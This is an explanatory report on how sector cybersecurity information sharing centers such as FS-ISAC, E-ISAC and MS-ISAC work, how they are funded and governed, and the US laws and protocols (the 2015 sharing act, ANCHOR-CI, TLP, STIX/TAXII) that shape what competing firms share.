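# Sector Information Sharing and Analysis Centers: How They Work, What They Have Achieved, and Whether Frontier AI Could Use One

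## What a sector information sharing center is

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a body, usually a non-profit, that collects, analyses and redistributes threat information among the organisations of one sector. Most of that information concerns attacks on computer systems, though many centers also circulate warnings about physical threats such as sabotage. A member is any organisation entitled to receive these warnings, whether or not it ever sends one in, and members are often competitors. Suppose a bank finds that criminals are sending its staff a forged invoice containing malicious software. It can report this to the financial center, whose analysts check the report, remove anything that would identify the bank and warn the other banks, some of which the same criminals will probably target next. The warning carries a colour label from the Traffic Light Protocol, which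 shows how far recipients may share it.

The best-known American center is FS-ISAC, which serves financial services. E-ISAC covers electricity, Health-ISAC serves hospitals and other health organizations, and WaterISAC serves drinking-water and wastewater utilities. The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC) serves state, local, tribal and territorial governments. Unlike the rest, the telecommunications center grew out of a federal coordinating office for telephone carriers. Most centers are funded by members' dues and governed by a board of members, though some have relied heavily on federal money.

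### What members share and what they hold back

Much of the traffic consists of indicators, which are technical traces of an attack that others can search for or block. One example is the web address from which the forged invoice fetches its malicious software, which a second bank can add to a blocklist within minutes. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, such as a bug in a remote-access tool that lets an outsider log in without a password. An attacker technique is a method, such as phoning the help desk, pretending to be a locked-out employee, and asking for a new password. Techniques tend to outlast indicators, because criminals can rent a new web address in an afternoon but will keep making the same phone call as long as it works.

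Economists would class what a center produces as a club good, meaning that many can use it at once but the center can exclude non-members. Forty banks can block a malicious address as easily as one can, but a bank that never joined does not hear of it. Members can still free-ride by using what others share while withholding useful information of their own. A bank might feed every warning into its firewall, for example, but never report its own break-ins. Excluding non-members does not prevent this, because the silent bank has paid its dues. Banks have a reason to stay silent, since reporting an intrusion takes analysts' time and risks the bank's reputation, while other banks get most of the benefit.

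### From one proposed center to many

The idea of sector information sharing centers came from the US government. In October 1997 a presidential commission called for a national effort to secure telecommunications, banking, energy, transportation and essential government services. The White House's *Protecting America's Critical Infrastructures* (1998) described these systems as increasingly vulnerable and interconnected. Computer networks were linking them, and the people who might exploit those links ranged from "mischievous teenage hackers" to "information warriors from foreign countries", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructures*. Private companies owned most of the systems, so the government could not defend them, or even learn how often they were attacked, without the owners' help.

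President Clinton responded on 22 May 1998 with the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), usually shortened to PDD-63. The plan then was for a single center. According to the abstract of the accompanying white paper at the Office of Justice Programs, federal officials were to encourage the creation of "the" Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which would gather and analyse private-sector information and pass it both to industry and to the National Infrastructure Protection Center, a threat-assessment unit run by the FBI. The government left the design largely to industry, which instead built a separate center for each sector. Financial firms opened theirs in 1999, and by February 2001 the information technology sector had announced one too, the Congressional Research Service (2001) reported. The choice is understandable, since a warning about fraudulent wire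 transfers is of little use to a water utility, and people share more readily with counterparts whose work they know.

Later presidential directives replaced PDD-63, but the centers remained. Car makers, airlines, retailers, hotels, space companies and university networks have set up their own, as have cryptocurrency firms, which did not exist in 1998. The National Council of ISACs, the umbrella body for the American centers, has listed about two dozen members, and more centers operate outside it.

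The model has also spread outside the United States, with some changes. Japan follows the American pattern closely, with separate centers for finance, electricity, medicine, transport, communications and general trading houses. The European energy center includes utilities, technology suppliers, universities and public bodies. India has a non-profit ISAC that works alongside the state agency for critical infrastructure. An Australian ISAC admits operators from several sectors, which departs considerably from the original idea of a center for a single sector.

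An information sharing and analysis organisation (ISAO) is a looser kind of group, which President Obama promoted in an executive order signed in February 2015. Companies can form an ISAO around any common interest, such as a city, a type of customer or a single large event. Small firms and professional practices that serve every sector without belonging to one were obvious candidates. An ISAC is technically a type of ISAO that serves a whole sector and usually has some recognition from the sector's industry bodies and the federal agency responsible for it. No law restricts the use of either name, so the name alone doesn't reliably indicate how much a group shares.

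### The law on sharing

A company that has just found an intruder in its network has legal reasons to keep quiet about it. Customers may sue if the logs it shares contain their data, or if its warning suggests that it was careless. Lawyers worry about antitrust law whenever competitors meet regularly to exchange information, whatever the subject. A government agency that receives a report may use it as evidence in an enforcement case, or release it to a journalist who files a freedom-of-information request.

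Congress addressed these fears in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shares its initials with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal body that most people mean by "CISA". Sharing under the Act is voluntary. The Act covers "cyber threat indicators", which include vulnerabilities and techniques as well as technical traces, and "defensive measures", such as a rule for detecting a particular piece of malicious software. *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), by the law firm Perkins Coie, explains that companies are exempt from antitrust liability for exchanging such material with one another and from liability for monitoring their own systems for security purposes. The material they share is exempt from freedom-of-information requests and keeps its status as a trade secret or privileged communication, and federal agencies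 may use it only for cybersecurity. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, emphasizes that the Act overrides conflicting laws, including state laws, which freed companies from the fear of ruinous litigation. Before sharing, a company must remove personal data that it knows to be irrelevant to the threat, and the Act does not protect rivals who use the exchange to fix prices.

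The Act's original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and funding bills have since extended it temporarily. It lapsed for six weeks during that autumn's government shutdown, until an appropriations bill of 12 November restored it through 30 January 2026. It then lapsed again for a few days. On 3 February, President Trump signed an extension that ran to 30 September 2026 and applied retroactively from the original expiry. The extension changed only the sunset date, as the law firm Hunton noted in *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026). Another stopgap bill in September extended the Act to 11 December.

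Hardly anyone in Congress opposes the Act itself. The main obstacle has been Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security committee. He said in an interview for Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he would support a long renewal only with an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The House version of the annual defense bill would extend the Act through 2035, and 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders on 1 November asking them to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). At that point the Senate had not begun floor debate on its own version.

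At the start of December 2026, the Act was days from a third lapse. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reported that lawmakers had not agreed on new funding by 1 December and that their main dispute was over money for the war with Iran. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* said another stopgap looked inevitable, and the White House had suggested that it could run to 31 March. The stopgap would probably extend the Act, as the earlier ones did, but only if Congress writes the extension in. The longer-term outlook has also changed, because Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Paul will then lose his chairmanship, but Gary Peters, the Democrat behind the Senate's ten-year renewal bills, is retiring.

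It is hard to say how much sharing would stop without the Act. Wiley Rein credited the Act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telecommunications networks. Industry associations told House leaders in July that a lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse for finding and patching vulnerabilities (quoted in Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). Both claims come from parties that want the Act renewed, and neither is based on a comparison of sharing with and without it.

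Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a membership body through which companies exchange threat intelligence, also wants the protection renewed, but he told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" since the long-term authority expired. He thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting to share, or from sharing more. This is plausible, because a company still deciding whether to join has to consult its lawyers now, while an established member cleared its sharing with them years ago. But it is one executive's impression, and companies could reasonably have bet in autumn 2025 that Congress would restore the protection retroactively, as it did.

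### Talking to the government: CIPAC and ANCHOR-CI

The 2015 Act protects what companies tell one another, which is most of an ISAC's business, as well as the indicators they send to the government. For almost two decades, industry and officials talked more frankly about which weaknesses worried them and what to do about them under a separate framework, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set it up in March 2006, according to HIPAA Journal. Each sector had a council of leading operators and trade associations and another of the government agencies that dealt with them. CIPAC was not an ISAC and did not distribute warnings. Its main attraction was an exemption from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally opens the meetings of such bodies to the public.

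DHS abolished CIPAC in March 2025 with little explanation, four months after CISA's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2024). Smart Cities Dive reported that, according to industry representatives, their sectors then stopped discussing some sensitive issues with the government. On 1 July 2026, the department published a notice creating a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), for an initial two years. ANCHOR-CI keeps the sector councils and adds cross-sector councils, regional councils, and councils for industries that do not fit one sector.

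CIPAC was also exempt from open-meeting law, although CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* presented the exemption as a key difference between CIPAC and its replacement. The clearer change is in who decides membership. Industry councils under CIPAC largely chose their own members. CISA must now approve councils, their leaders and their member organisations, and its director can appoint more, according to HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* by Kelly Rae Murray, a former CISA official who runs a cross-sector coordination body. Supporters may see this as more consistent. Bob Kolasky, another former CISA official, told CyberScoop that he wanted a consistent process so that a seat would not depend on the goodwill of a particular agency or administration.

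The louder complaint is about liability. Smart Cities Dive reported that ANCHOR-CI lacks CIPAC's liability protections, which an analyst's note in WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* called one of the old framework's most important aspects. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of Health-ISAC, said executives had relied on those protections when speaking candidly about vulnerabilities.

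It is unclear exactly what protection from lawsuits has been lost. CISA's 2024 notice cited the codified version of section 871 of the Homeland Security Act as the authority for CIPAC, and *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) notes that ANCHOR-CI operates under the same section. Section 871 lets the secretary create advisory committees and exempt them from open-meeting law, but it does not give anyone immunity from lawsuits. Smart Cities Dive did not identify the clause that did, so the protection may have been in the terms of the old charter or in what participants understood the framework to promise. Either way, legal uncertainty can keep companies from sharing information. DHS can settle attendance and record-keeping in ANCHOR-CI's bylaws, but only Congress can grant an exemption from antitrust or liability law, and its existing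 exemption for sharing threat information is in the 2015 Act.

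## How a threat report travels among competing firms

Suppose the forged invoice reaches a bank's accounts department and a clerk opens it. The attached software contacts a web address for instructions, and the bank's security team later notices the traffic. The team now has the address, the file's fingerprint, the wording of the email, the clerk's name and a rough idea of what the attacker reached afterwards. Other banks could use nearly all of this except the clerk's name. But some of it would embarrass the bank, and some might interest its regulator or a customer's lawyer.

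### What the bank sends and what it removes

Under FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, members submit information voluntarily, so the center cannot require the bank to report. The bank can send the web address and the file's fingerprint without mentioning that the clerk opened the invoice. A submission should concern something that happened to the member, to another financial firm or to a supplier or service they depend on, because members can already read public news. Suitable material includes attempted account takeovers, unpublished vulnerabilities and lessons from past incidents.

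The bank must also remove anything that could harm its customers or staff. CI-ISAC's *CI ISAC Info Sharing Guidelines* (2024), from the Australian center that admits several sectors, prohibit sharing personal data, confidential company information, credit card numbers and leaked company data. CI-ISAC (2026) requires a member that receives such material by accident to destroy it and discreetly tell the member it came from.

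Removing details protects the bank but makes the report less useful. Suppose the invoice imitated a real supplier that only four banks use. Naming the supplier would narrow the possible victims to those four, so a cautious lawyer would delete the name, even though those banks most need to know it. Mohaisen, Al-Ibrahim and colleagues (2017) conjectured in *Rethinking Information Sharing for Actionable Threat Intelligence* that the context around an indicator is often as important as the indicator itself, and the supplier example shows why this is plausible.

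The center also removes the bank's name, though centers differ on when. FS-ISAC verifies who sent a report, then publishes the alert without attribution unless the sender agrees to be named. CI-ISAC anonymizes reports before its intelligence office processes them. Removing the name earlier protects the bank from a careless analyst as well as from its rivals, but it probably makes it harder for the analyst to call and ask what else the bank saw.

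A member can also reveal a name later by passing the warning on. REN-ISAC (2023), which serves universities and research networks, tells members to paraphrase its emails when sharing them, because the header of a forwarded message can reveal the mailing list and the sender.

### How far the warning may go

The bank next chooses a label from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP). A British government center devised the protocol in 1999, according to SecurityWeek's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 Brings Wording Improvements, Label Changes*. An international association, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), now maintains it. Version 2.0, from August 2022, is still current, according to *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a guide from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. The table summarises the levels in FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* and adds an invented example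 of each one's use. FIRST counts four labels and treats AMBER+STRICT as a variant of AMBER.

| Label | Who may receive the information | What the bank might mark this way |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients, such as the people in a meeting | The attacker is still inside the bank's network |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The attacker got in through a flaw that has no fix yet |
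| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients of the organisation who need to know | The web address and file fingerprint |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | A description of the invoice trick |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Advice to check invoices by phone |

Anyone who wants to share a report more widely than its label allows must first get the source's explicit permission. This reassures the source, but it can delay a warning while someone looks for the right person to ask. FS-ISAC treats an unmarked report as AMBER, so if a member in a hurry forgets the label, the report still gets a fairly strict one.

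The labels are simple enough to use in a crisis, although centers do not all apply them in the same way. FS-ISAC's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations* still use the older name WHITE for CLEAR and omit AMBER+STRICT. The differences over who may receive AMBER information matter more. FIRST lets a recipient pass it to clients, meaning those who rely on the recipient for security services. The American FS-ISAC lets a bank pass it to contractors who help protect the bank, provided that their contracts require confidentiality. The Australian CI-ISAC forbids passing it to outside service providers unless the provider has signed a non-disclosure agreement with the center or is itself a member. So a small firm whose contractor runs its firewall could act on an AMBER warning at once under the American rule, but under the Australian rule it might have to wait for the contractor to sign an agreement.

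### Checking the report and sending it on

Members of FS-ISAC can submit a report through a web portal called SHARE, in a secure chat service, by email or directly to the center's analysts. If a member uses the portal, software automatically extracts the indicators and compares them with earlier reports and commercial databases, a process called enrichment. An analyst assesses each submission before the center sends an alert to the relevant groups of members. Members also discuss threats on regional calls twice a month, and the center can arrange a special call in a crisis.

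The comparison may show that someone registered the web address yesterday and that a second bank reported it this morning, which would be good grounds for a quick alert. If the address instead belongs to a file-sharing service that thousands of honest businesses use, the analyst should tell members to block only the malicious link. Skipping this check would save time but could leave twenty banks unable to open documents from their suppliers.

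Until fairly recently, much of the delay was clerical. Scott Algeier, executive director of the information technology center, recalled in Splunk's *Partner Spotlight* that people copied indicators out of spreadsheets and PDFs, compiled them and sent them to members, who then pasted them into their own tools. The article promotes the product that replaced this routine, but his description of the routine is believable.

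Computers now do most of the copying, using two technical standards. Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX) is a common format for describing a threat, and Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information (TAXII) is a method computers use to fetch these descriptions from one another. The Department of Homeland Security contributed the original specifications to OASIS, an industry standards body, which approved the current version of both, 2.1, in June 2021 (OASIS, 2021).

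A STIX file is a set of labelled items with labelled links between them. OASIS's *Introduction to Structured Threat Information Expression* gives the example of a campaign against a bank, with links from the campaign to an attacker, from the attacker to a piece of malicious software, and from the software to the web domain it communicates with. The forged invoice would fit the same pattern. A firewall needs only the domain, but an investigator who finds that domain in a bank's records can follow the links to learn what software to look for. Recipients can reply in the same format. In a walkthrough by OASIS, one organisation shares an indicator, and another detects an attack with it and sends back a "sighting". The first bank can learn from sightings that the campaign has spread, provided other banks send them.

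To get reports through TAXII, a member's computer connects to the center's server over an encrypted web connection and requests the contents of a collection. A center can keep separate collections for separate trust groups. OASIS's *Introduction to TAXII* also describes channels that would push new information to subscribers, but version 2.1 only reserves the terms for them without defining how they work. A bank whose computer checks once an hour will therefore receive a warning, on average, half an hour after it reaches the server.

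Automation also complicates the labels, because a computer needs an exact rule where a person who reads AMBER at the top of an email can judge whom to tell. FIRST leaves that rule to the designers of each automated exchange, so a bank that connects two systems has to check that the second enforces the limits set in the first.

### Why rivals put up with it

HSToday's *CISA Publishes User Guide to Prepare for Nov. 1 Move* (2022) noted that TLP has no legal force of its own. Members are bound to follow it by the agreements they sign. FS-ISAC vets applicants and admits only regulated financial firms and financial industry associations as full members. Companies that sell security products take part on separate terms and cannot use the members' portal or chat. A firm that leaves must still keep AMBER and RED information to itself.

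FS-ISAC's *End User License Agreement* lets members use the center's content only for their "internal operational purposes". A security company may not sell the invoice warning as part of a product, and a rival bank may not quote it in a pitch to nervous customers. If a firm breaks the agreement, the center can cut it off and keep its fees. CI-ISAC goes further in principle and forbids members from gaining any competitive advantage from what they learn through it.

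Such promises are hard to enforce. A bank that worked out which rival had been breached could call the rival's largest customers without mentioning the breach. CI-ISAC can expel a member for breaking its rules, but an injured member cannot sue for contractual damages under those rules. FS-ISAC sends disputes to arbitration, and neither the parties nor the arbitrator may normally reveal that a case exists, so outsiders cannot tell how common abuse is.

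Antitrust rules impose another limit. FS-ISAC forbids members to discuss prices or business plans, or to use its forums to recommend boycotting any product. If the attacker entered through a faulty remote-access tool, members can tell one another about the fault and how to block it, but they cannot use the center to agree to drop the vendor.

Centers also let members share a report with a smaller audience. FS-ISAC can restrict an alert by membership tier, region or shared interest, and the source of a RED report must say who may see it. People speak more frankly to eight counterparts they know than to thousands of strangers, but firms outside the group miss the warning. Mohaisen and colleagues pointed out that attackers can then use an unwarned firm's systems to attack the trusted members. For example, if a group keeps the invoice warning to itself, an attacker may hijack an unwarned supplier's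 mailbox and use it to send the group the next forged invoice. They also warned that a participant may misuse what it receives, a risk that vetting can reduce but not remove.

### What reaches the government

FS-ISAC keeps regulators out of its member channels, except for authorised staff who need the warnings to protect their own agency's systems. Central banks and supervisors have a separate forum, where FS-ISAC likewise promises that submissions will "pose no competitive threat". Without this separation, the bank's security team would be describing its failures to regulators who can fine the bank.

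Unlike with regulators, the center works regularly with government security agencies. FS-ISAC has two liaisons with CISA's operations center and two with a British government program, mainly so that official warnings can reach its members. It shares information from a member with the agencies only with that member's explicit permission, and it withholds the member's name. The White House's *Doubling Down on Trusted Partnerships* (2024) accepted the principle that the government should respect the wishes of anyone who shares information in confidence.

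A court order can compel disclosure of confidential information. FS-ISAC expects advance notice in that case, where the law allows it, so that the affected firms can object. A bank that tells a center about a breach must still meet any legal duty to report it to a regulator. Because of the permission rule, an agency that could connect the invoice to an attack on hospitals may never see the bank's evidence.

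### How many banks hear in time

The value of sharing a report depends on lead time, the time between when a member receives a warning and when the attack reaches that member. In a hypothetical example, an attacker sends the forged invoice to 20 banks, one an hour. The first bank takes two hours to notice, and the center then takes three hours to check the report and send an alert.

The alert goes out five hours after the first email. Six banks have received the invoice by then, the sixth just as the alert goes out. The other 14 get the alert before the invoice, from one hour ahead for the seventh bank to 14 hours ahead for the twentieth. The table shows what happens if the center checks faster, or if only half the warned banks act.

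| Time to check and send | Alert goes out after | Banks already attacked | Banks warned in time | Protected if half act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 5 hours | 6 | 14 | 7 |
| 30 minutes | 2.5 hours | 3 | 17 | 8 or 9 |

If everyone acts, faster checking saves three banks. Raising the share of banks that act from half to all saves seven, even with the slow check. Cutting the check from 30 minutes to zero would save no more banks, because the third invoice arrives just as the first bank notices the attack.

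The number of banks warned in time depends on how fast the attacker sends the invoices. If they go out every ten minutes, the last one arrives after three hours and ten minutes. No bank would then be warned in time if the check takes three hours, but four still would be if it takes 30 minutes. If all 20 invoices go out at once, no bank gets any lead time by this definition. The alert could still help, since a bank can search its mailboxes and delete the invoice before a clerk opens it.

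The assumption that half the recipients do nothing is plausible. Large organisations face more than 3,000 security alerts a day, and many leave nearly half of them uninvestigated, according to Fuchs (2026), a paper on using AI in security operations. Most of those alerts come from a company's own monitoring tools, so the figure does not measure how members treat a center's warnings, but the same tired people probably read both. SANS Institute's *91% of CISOs Value Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) similarly reported that 91 percent of chief information security officers valued threat intelligence, but only 26 percent said it drove their decisions.

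### Automated sorting and false alarms

Centers have automated the routine parts of this work but are more hesitant about AI. FS-ISAC uses software to extract and look up indicators but keeps an analyst in the process. In September 2026, after a summer of attacks on water utilities, WaterISAC announced that it would adopt a threat intelligence platform from Cyware. Starks (2026) reported in *WaterISAC reckons with range of threats after summer of cyberattacks* that the center chose Cyware partly because other ISACs already used it, which could make sharing between sectors easier.

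Cybersecurity Dive reports that Health-ISAC has been looking into whether AI could send alerts faster or compile public information for its daily reports. Compiling public information is a sensible place to start, because a mistake there exposes no member's secrets. A security practitioner told the outlet that she saw nothing on the market that people trusted with the necessary access. A bank that agreed to let four analysts read its report did not necessarily agree to let a language model read it, and members who come to doubt the integrity of the data may stop contributing.

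AI might help more with old indicators. An honest business may take over a web address that criminals have abandoned but that is still on hundreds of blocklists. Technology Decisions' *Four ways AI can finally make threat intelligence useful* blamed stale indicators and an excess of feeds for flooding security tools with false positives, and recommended automated systems that score indicators and retire them as they age. Determining how stale or accurate shared feeds are requires measurement.

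A false alarm also does more harm at a center than at a single bank, because every member that trusts the center may block the same harmless address within minutes. CI-ISAC requires members to correct information they later find to be wrong. REN-ISAC's *Information Sharing Policy* does not guarantee accuracy and leaves recipients to evaluate the information at their own risk. Every member therefore has to repeat some of the checking that the center was supposed to do once for all of them.

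The invented example gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a center can give up for speed. The 30-minute check warns 17 banks, while the three-hour check warns 14. If errors in the faster alerts led more than about 18 percent of the banks that used to act on them to stop, the faster center would protect fewer banks than the slower one.

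## Who pays for the centers and who governs them

Most American centers pay for their analysts and servers with members' dues. E-ISAC draws instead on a compulsory charge on the electricity industry, and MS-ISAC relied on federal money until the government withdrew it in 2025. Funders usually gain some influence over whom a center serves, and sometimes affect how much members are willing to tell it.

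### Finance and water: dues that rise with size

FS-ISAC bases each firm's annual dues on its "cyber risk exposure", which it judges by criteria such as assets, revenue and the number of customers for whom the firm clears trades. These criteria mostly measure size, which is easier to determine than a firm's likelihood of being attacked. FS-ISAC tells applicants that its fee tiers depend on a firm's industry and on its assets, revenue or assets under management.

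A global bank therefore pays more than a credit union for the same alert, even though sending it to one more member costs the center almost nothing. The bank has reason to accept this because the credit union's dues reduce what larger members must pay, and because the credit union may be the first to receive the next forged invoice and can then warn the others.

Security chiefs at larger firms, those in the top tiers (S and 1 to 3), can also attend a monthly confidential meeting called the CISO Congress, according to FS-ISAC. Smaller firms still have the regional threat calls and can join groups for their part of the industry, but they don't hear what the largest banks will share only with one another.

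Members control the center. FS-ISAC's *Who we are* describes a board elected from among the members. Regional committees of members guide the intelligence service and set the threat level for their region. Regulators have no part in choosing the board. A bank that thinks the center sends too many useless alerts can press for changes through these bodies, and if that fails it can stop paying. Firms outside the center and the public have no comparable say, even though a bank's customers also suffer when an attack on it succeeds.

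Eligible firms include banks, insurers, exchanges, payment companies, financial technology firms, critical utilities and companies that run other firms' security for a fee. Not all of them can become full members.

WaterISAC applies much the same model to a sector with less money. Its dues rise with the number of people a utility serves, and water industry associations appoint utility managers to its board. In a small town, even a low fee competes with repairs for money, yet the town may need the warnings more than a large city does. Starks reported that Tom Dobbins, the center's executive director, counted poor security practices at smaller utilities among the sector's biggest continuing weaknesses. Dobbins also named insecure connections through integrators, the contractors who install and link control equipment. An integrator may work for several utilities, so an attacker who breaches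 a small nonmember could then reach a larger member.

### Electricity: a charge that utilities cannot decline

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit that writes and enforces mandatory reliability standards for the power grid, runs E-ISAC. Grid owners and operators pay no separate subscription to the center, which NERC funds through charges called assessments. NERC divides these roughly according to how much electricity each area uses, and consumers eventually pay them through their bills.

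NERC's trustees approve the annual budget and submit it to the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). RTO Insider's *FERC Accepts 2026 ERO Budgets, Approves Waiver* reported that FERC accepted the 2026 budgets of NERC and its regional bodies and waived NERC's rules on the use of penalty money. E-ISAC's income is therefore more reliable than WaterISAC's, but utilities have to pay for the center's alerts even if they find them useless.

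Utilities have objected to the growth in NERC's assessments. The total will reach $153 million by 2029, up from $78 million in 2022, according to the American Public Power Association's *Comments on 2027 Business Plan and Budget* (2026), which two other public power groups signed. These figures cover all of NERC's work, so they do not show how fast spending on E-ISAC is growing. The groups asked NERC to hold annual growth slightly below 10 percent instead of the planned 10.3 percent. The request is fairly mild, since growth of 9.9 percent a year would still bring the 2029 total to about $151 million.

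Their other requests, which would change more, were for NERC to say what improvement it expected from each major investment, how it would measure that improvement, and whether its expanding threat intelligence work duplicated federal work. The question about duplication is reasonable, but federal agencies are an uncertain substitute. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by mid-2026 the Trump administration had cut CISA so heavily that many state and local officials no longer knew how far they could rely on it.

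NERC, E-ISAC's parent, can also penalise the utilities that report to the center. Suppose a utility finds an intruder on a control-room computer and then discovers its staff had missed a mandatory security update. Other utilities need to know how the intruder got in, but by giving a full account, the utility would also disclose that it had violated NERC's standards.

A policy that NERC's board adopted in 2013 bars the center's staff from passing information about possible violations to the NERC staff who audit and penalise utilities. If a utility reports an intruder and mentions that it missed a software update, the center's analysts can warn other utilities about the intruder without telling an auditor about the update. The policy covers only what the center passes on, so the auditor may still learn of the missed update from the utility's records or during a routine inspection.

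The two parts of NERC have the same leadership. Minutes of a trustees' meeting on 16 April 2026 list both E-ISAC's chief executive, Michael Ball, and the senior vice president for regulatory oversight among NERC's staff (NERC, 2026). A cautious utility lawyer therefore has to trust a rule within one organisation, whereas a bank's lawyer can rely on FS-ISAC being separate from the regulator. The shared leadership does not suggest that either official passes on anything improper.

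NERC's incident reporting standard requires utilities to notify both E-ISAC and CISA of certain attacks, and auditors may ask for proof that they did. An auditor can therefore find out that an incident occurred, even if the center's analysts keep their conversation with the utility confidential.

There is little public evidence on whether utilities trust this arrangement. The number of reports E-ISAC receives would be a poor measure of trust because some are compulsory. The public power groups did not mention the separation in their budget comments, but a budget consultation is an odd place to raise it, and utilities have reason to be tactful with an organisation that audits them. The best test would be to compare what utilities tell E-ISAC with what they tell one another privately about the same incidents, but outsiders cannot see either.

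### State and local government: the end of federal funding

MS-ISAC is a division of the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit. It began receiving federal support in 2005, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026), and for about two decades its members paid nothing. A county could receive threat warnings, get help after a break-in and rely on a round-the-clock security operations center.

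The government ended this arrangement in stages. Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025) reported that CISA announced a $10 million cut in March 2025 and ended its remaining cooperative agreement with CIS on 30 September. CIS had been paying for the affected services itself since 6 March, according to its *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*. That year it spent roughly $1 million a month on the center, more than it could sustain for long.

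Thirty security professionals, including the former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, wrote to Congress on 3 September to try to change the decision, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cuts Federal Funding for MS-ISAC Cybersecurity Program*. Congress did not restore the money, and the center began charging for membership.

Economists call this a natural experiment because an outside decision changed one condition, the price, and researchers can compare what happened before and after. The table uses membership figures that CIS gave to Cybersecurity Dive eight months after the funding ended.

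| | 30 September 2025 | About eight months later |
|---|---|---|
| Member organisations | 18,574 | 5,618 |
| States and territories | 56 | 23 |
| Cost to members | Free | Paid, with subsidies for some small localities |
| Main services | Warnings, incident response, 24-hour operations center | The same for members, with a smaller staff |

The center lost about 70 percent of its members. Of those that remained or joined, about 2,700 were local organisations with their own memberships, and another 2,895 belonged through 15 states that bought membership for all their localities. StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026) had counted 11 such states in February, so this part of the membership was growing.

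Local members that hold their own memberships equal about one-seventh of the earlier local membership. This share understates how many localities were willing to pay, because a town has no reason to buy a membership when its state buys for everyone. It may also overstate how many paid full price, since 254 of 1,592 jurisdictions with annual budgets below $25 million received free or discounted membership.

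Governments left for different reasons. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies lost what a state official called "a shared operating picture". Kentucky reviewed its own security programs and decided that membership was not worth the money. Connecticut found the money but was unsure it could do so again. Many governments had passed their budgets before they knew there would be a fee. John Gilligan, the president of CIS, called keeping almost half the states a "huge success" in those circumstances.

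Membership fell much more than the amount of data the center collected. The center still received data from roughly 400,000 protected computers and other devices, thousands of users of a service that blocks malicious web domains, and nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors, all only slightly fewer than before. Many of the organisations that left had probably contributed little data, as one would expect if the members with the most equipment also had the most money.

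The Center for Internet Security's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* judged the effect on its threat intelligence "minimal overall" and in some respects positive. The data figures make this more believable than an assurance alone. But CIS was trying to sell memberships when it made that assessment, and counties that no longer receive its warnings can't benefit from them, however good they are.

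### What the before-and-after figures cannot tell

The membership count does not show how many organisations had been using the center. Membership was free, so an organisation could join, never use the services and still be counted among the 18,574. Gilligan said that thousands of localities had neither cancelled nor started to pay, and that the center had begun removing those that made little use of its services. The loss of active members may therefore have been smaller than 70 percent. Because the removals were slow, some localities probably kept receiving services for months without paying.

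Price was not the only obstacle. The Center for Internet Security's *Standing Strong Together* says that statewide purchases have made more than 25,000 local governments eligible for membership. If that figure dates from about the same time as the count of 2,895 governments enrolled through their states, only about one in nine eligible governments had signed up, even though their states had already paid. The rest may not have known about the offer, or may have had nobody to read the warnings.

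The figures also cannot show whether leaving made a town more likely to suffer a successful attack. Towns that left were probably poorer than those that stayed, and poorer towns tend to have weaker defenses already. The cuts to CISA happened over the same period and could have contributed to any rise in break-ins. A town that gives up its intrusion sensor may stop noticing some attacks, so its recorded incidents could fall while its security gets worse.

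Some departing members have probably found substitutes. School districts, for example, have K12 SIX, a separate center for primary and secondary schools. The Global Resilience Federation, a non-profit, founded it in 2020 and still owns it. A district that belonged to both centers and dropped one lost less than a rural water system with no other source of warnings. A better study would follow individual organisations and record what they used before the fee, what replaced it, and which later attacks a warning could have stopped.

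The episode shows that a free service can lose most of its members within months when it starts charging, even if many of them consider it useful. The short notice makes the loss look larger than it would have been after a planned change. CIS hoped that states would include the fee in budgets starting on 1 July 2026, and Gilligan did not expect more stability until the end of the year.

Federal money may return indirectly, because governments can now spend federal cybersecurity grants on MS-ISAC membership, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*. The center has to persuade each government that membership is a better use of a grant than, say, new firewalls. Senator Mark Warner would rather restore direct funding and has proposed a bill to do so. He has also written to every governor to ask for support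 for state and local cyber defense, according to *Warner unveils bill to restore cyber information-sharing program funding* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

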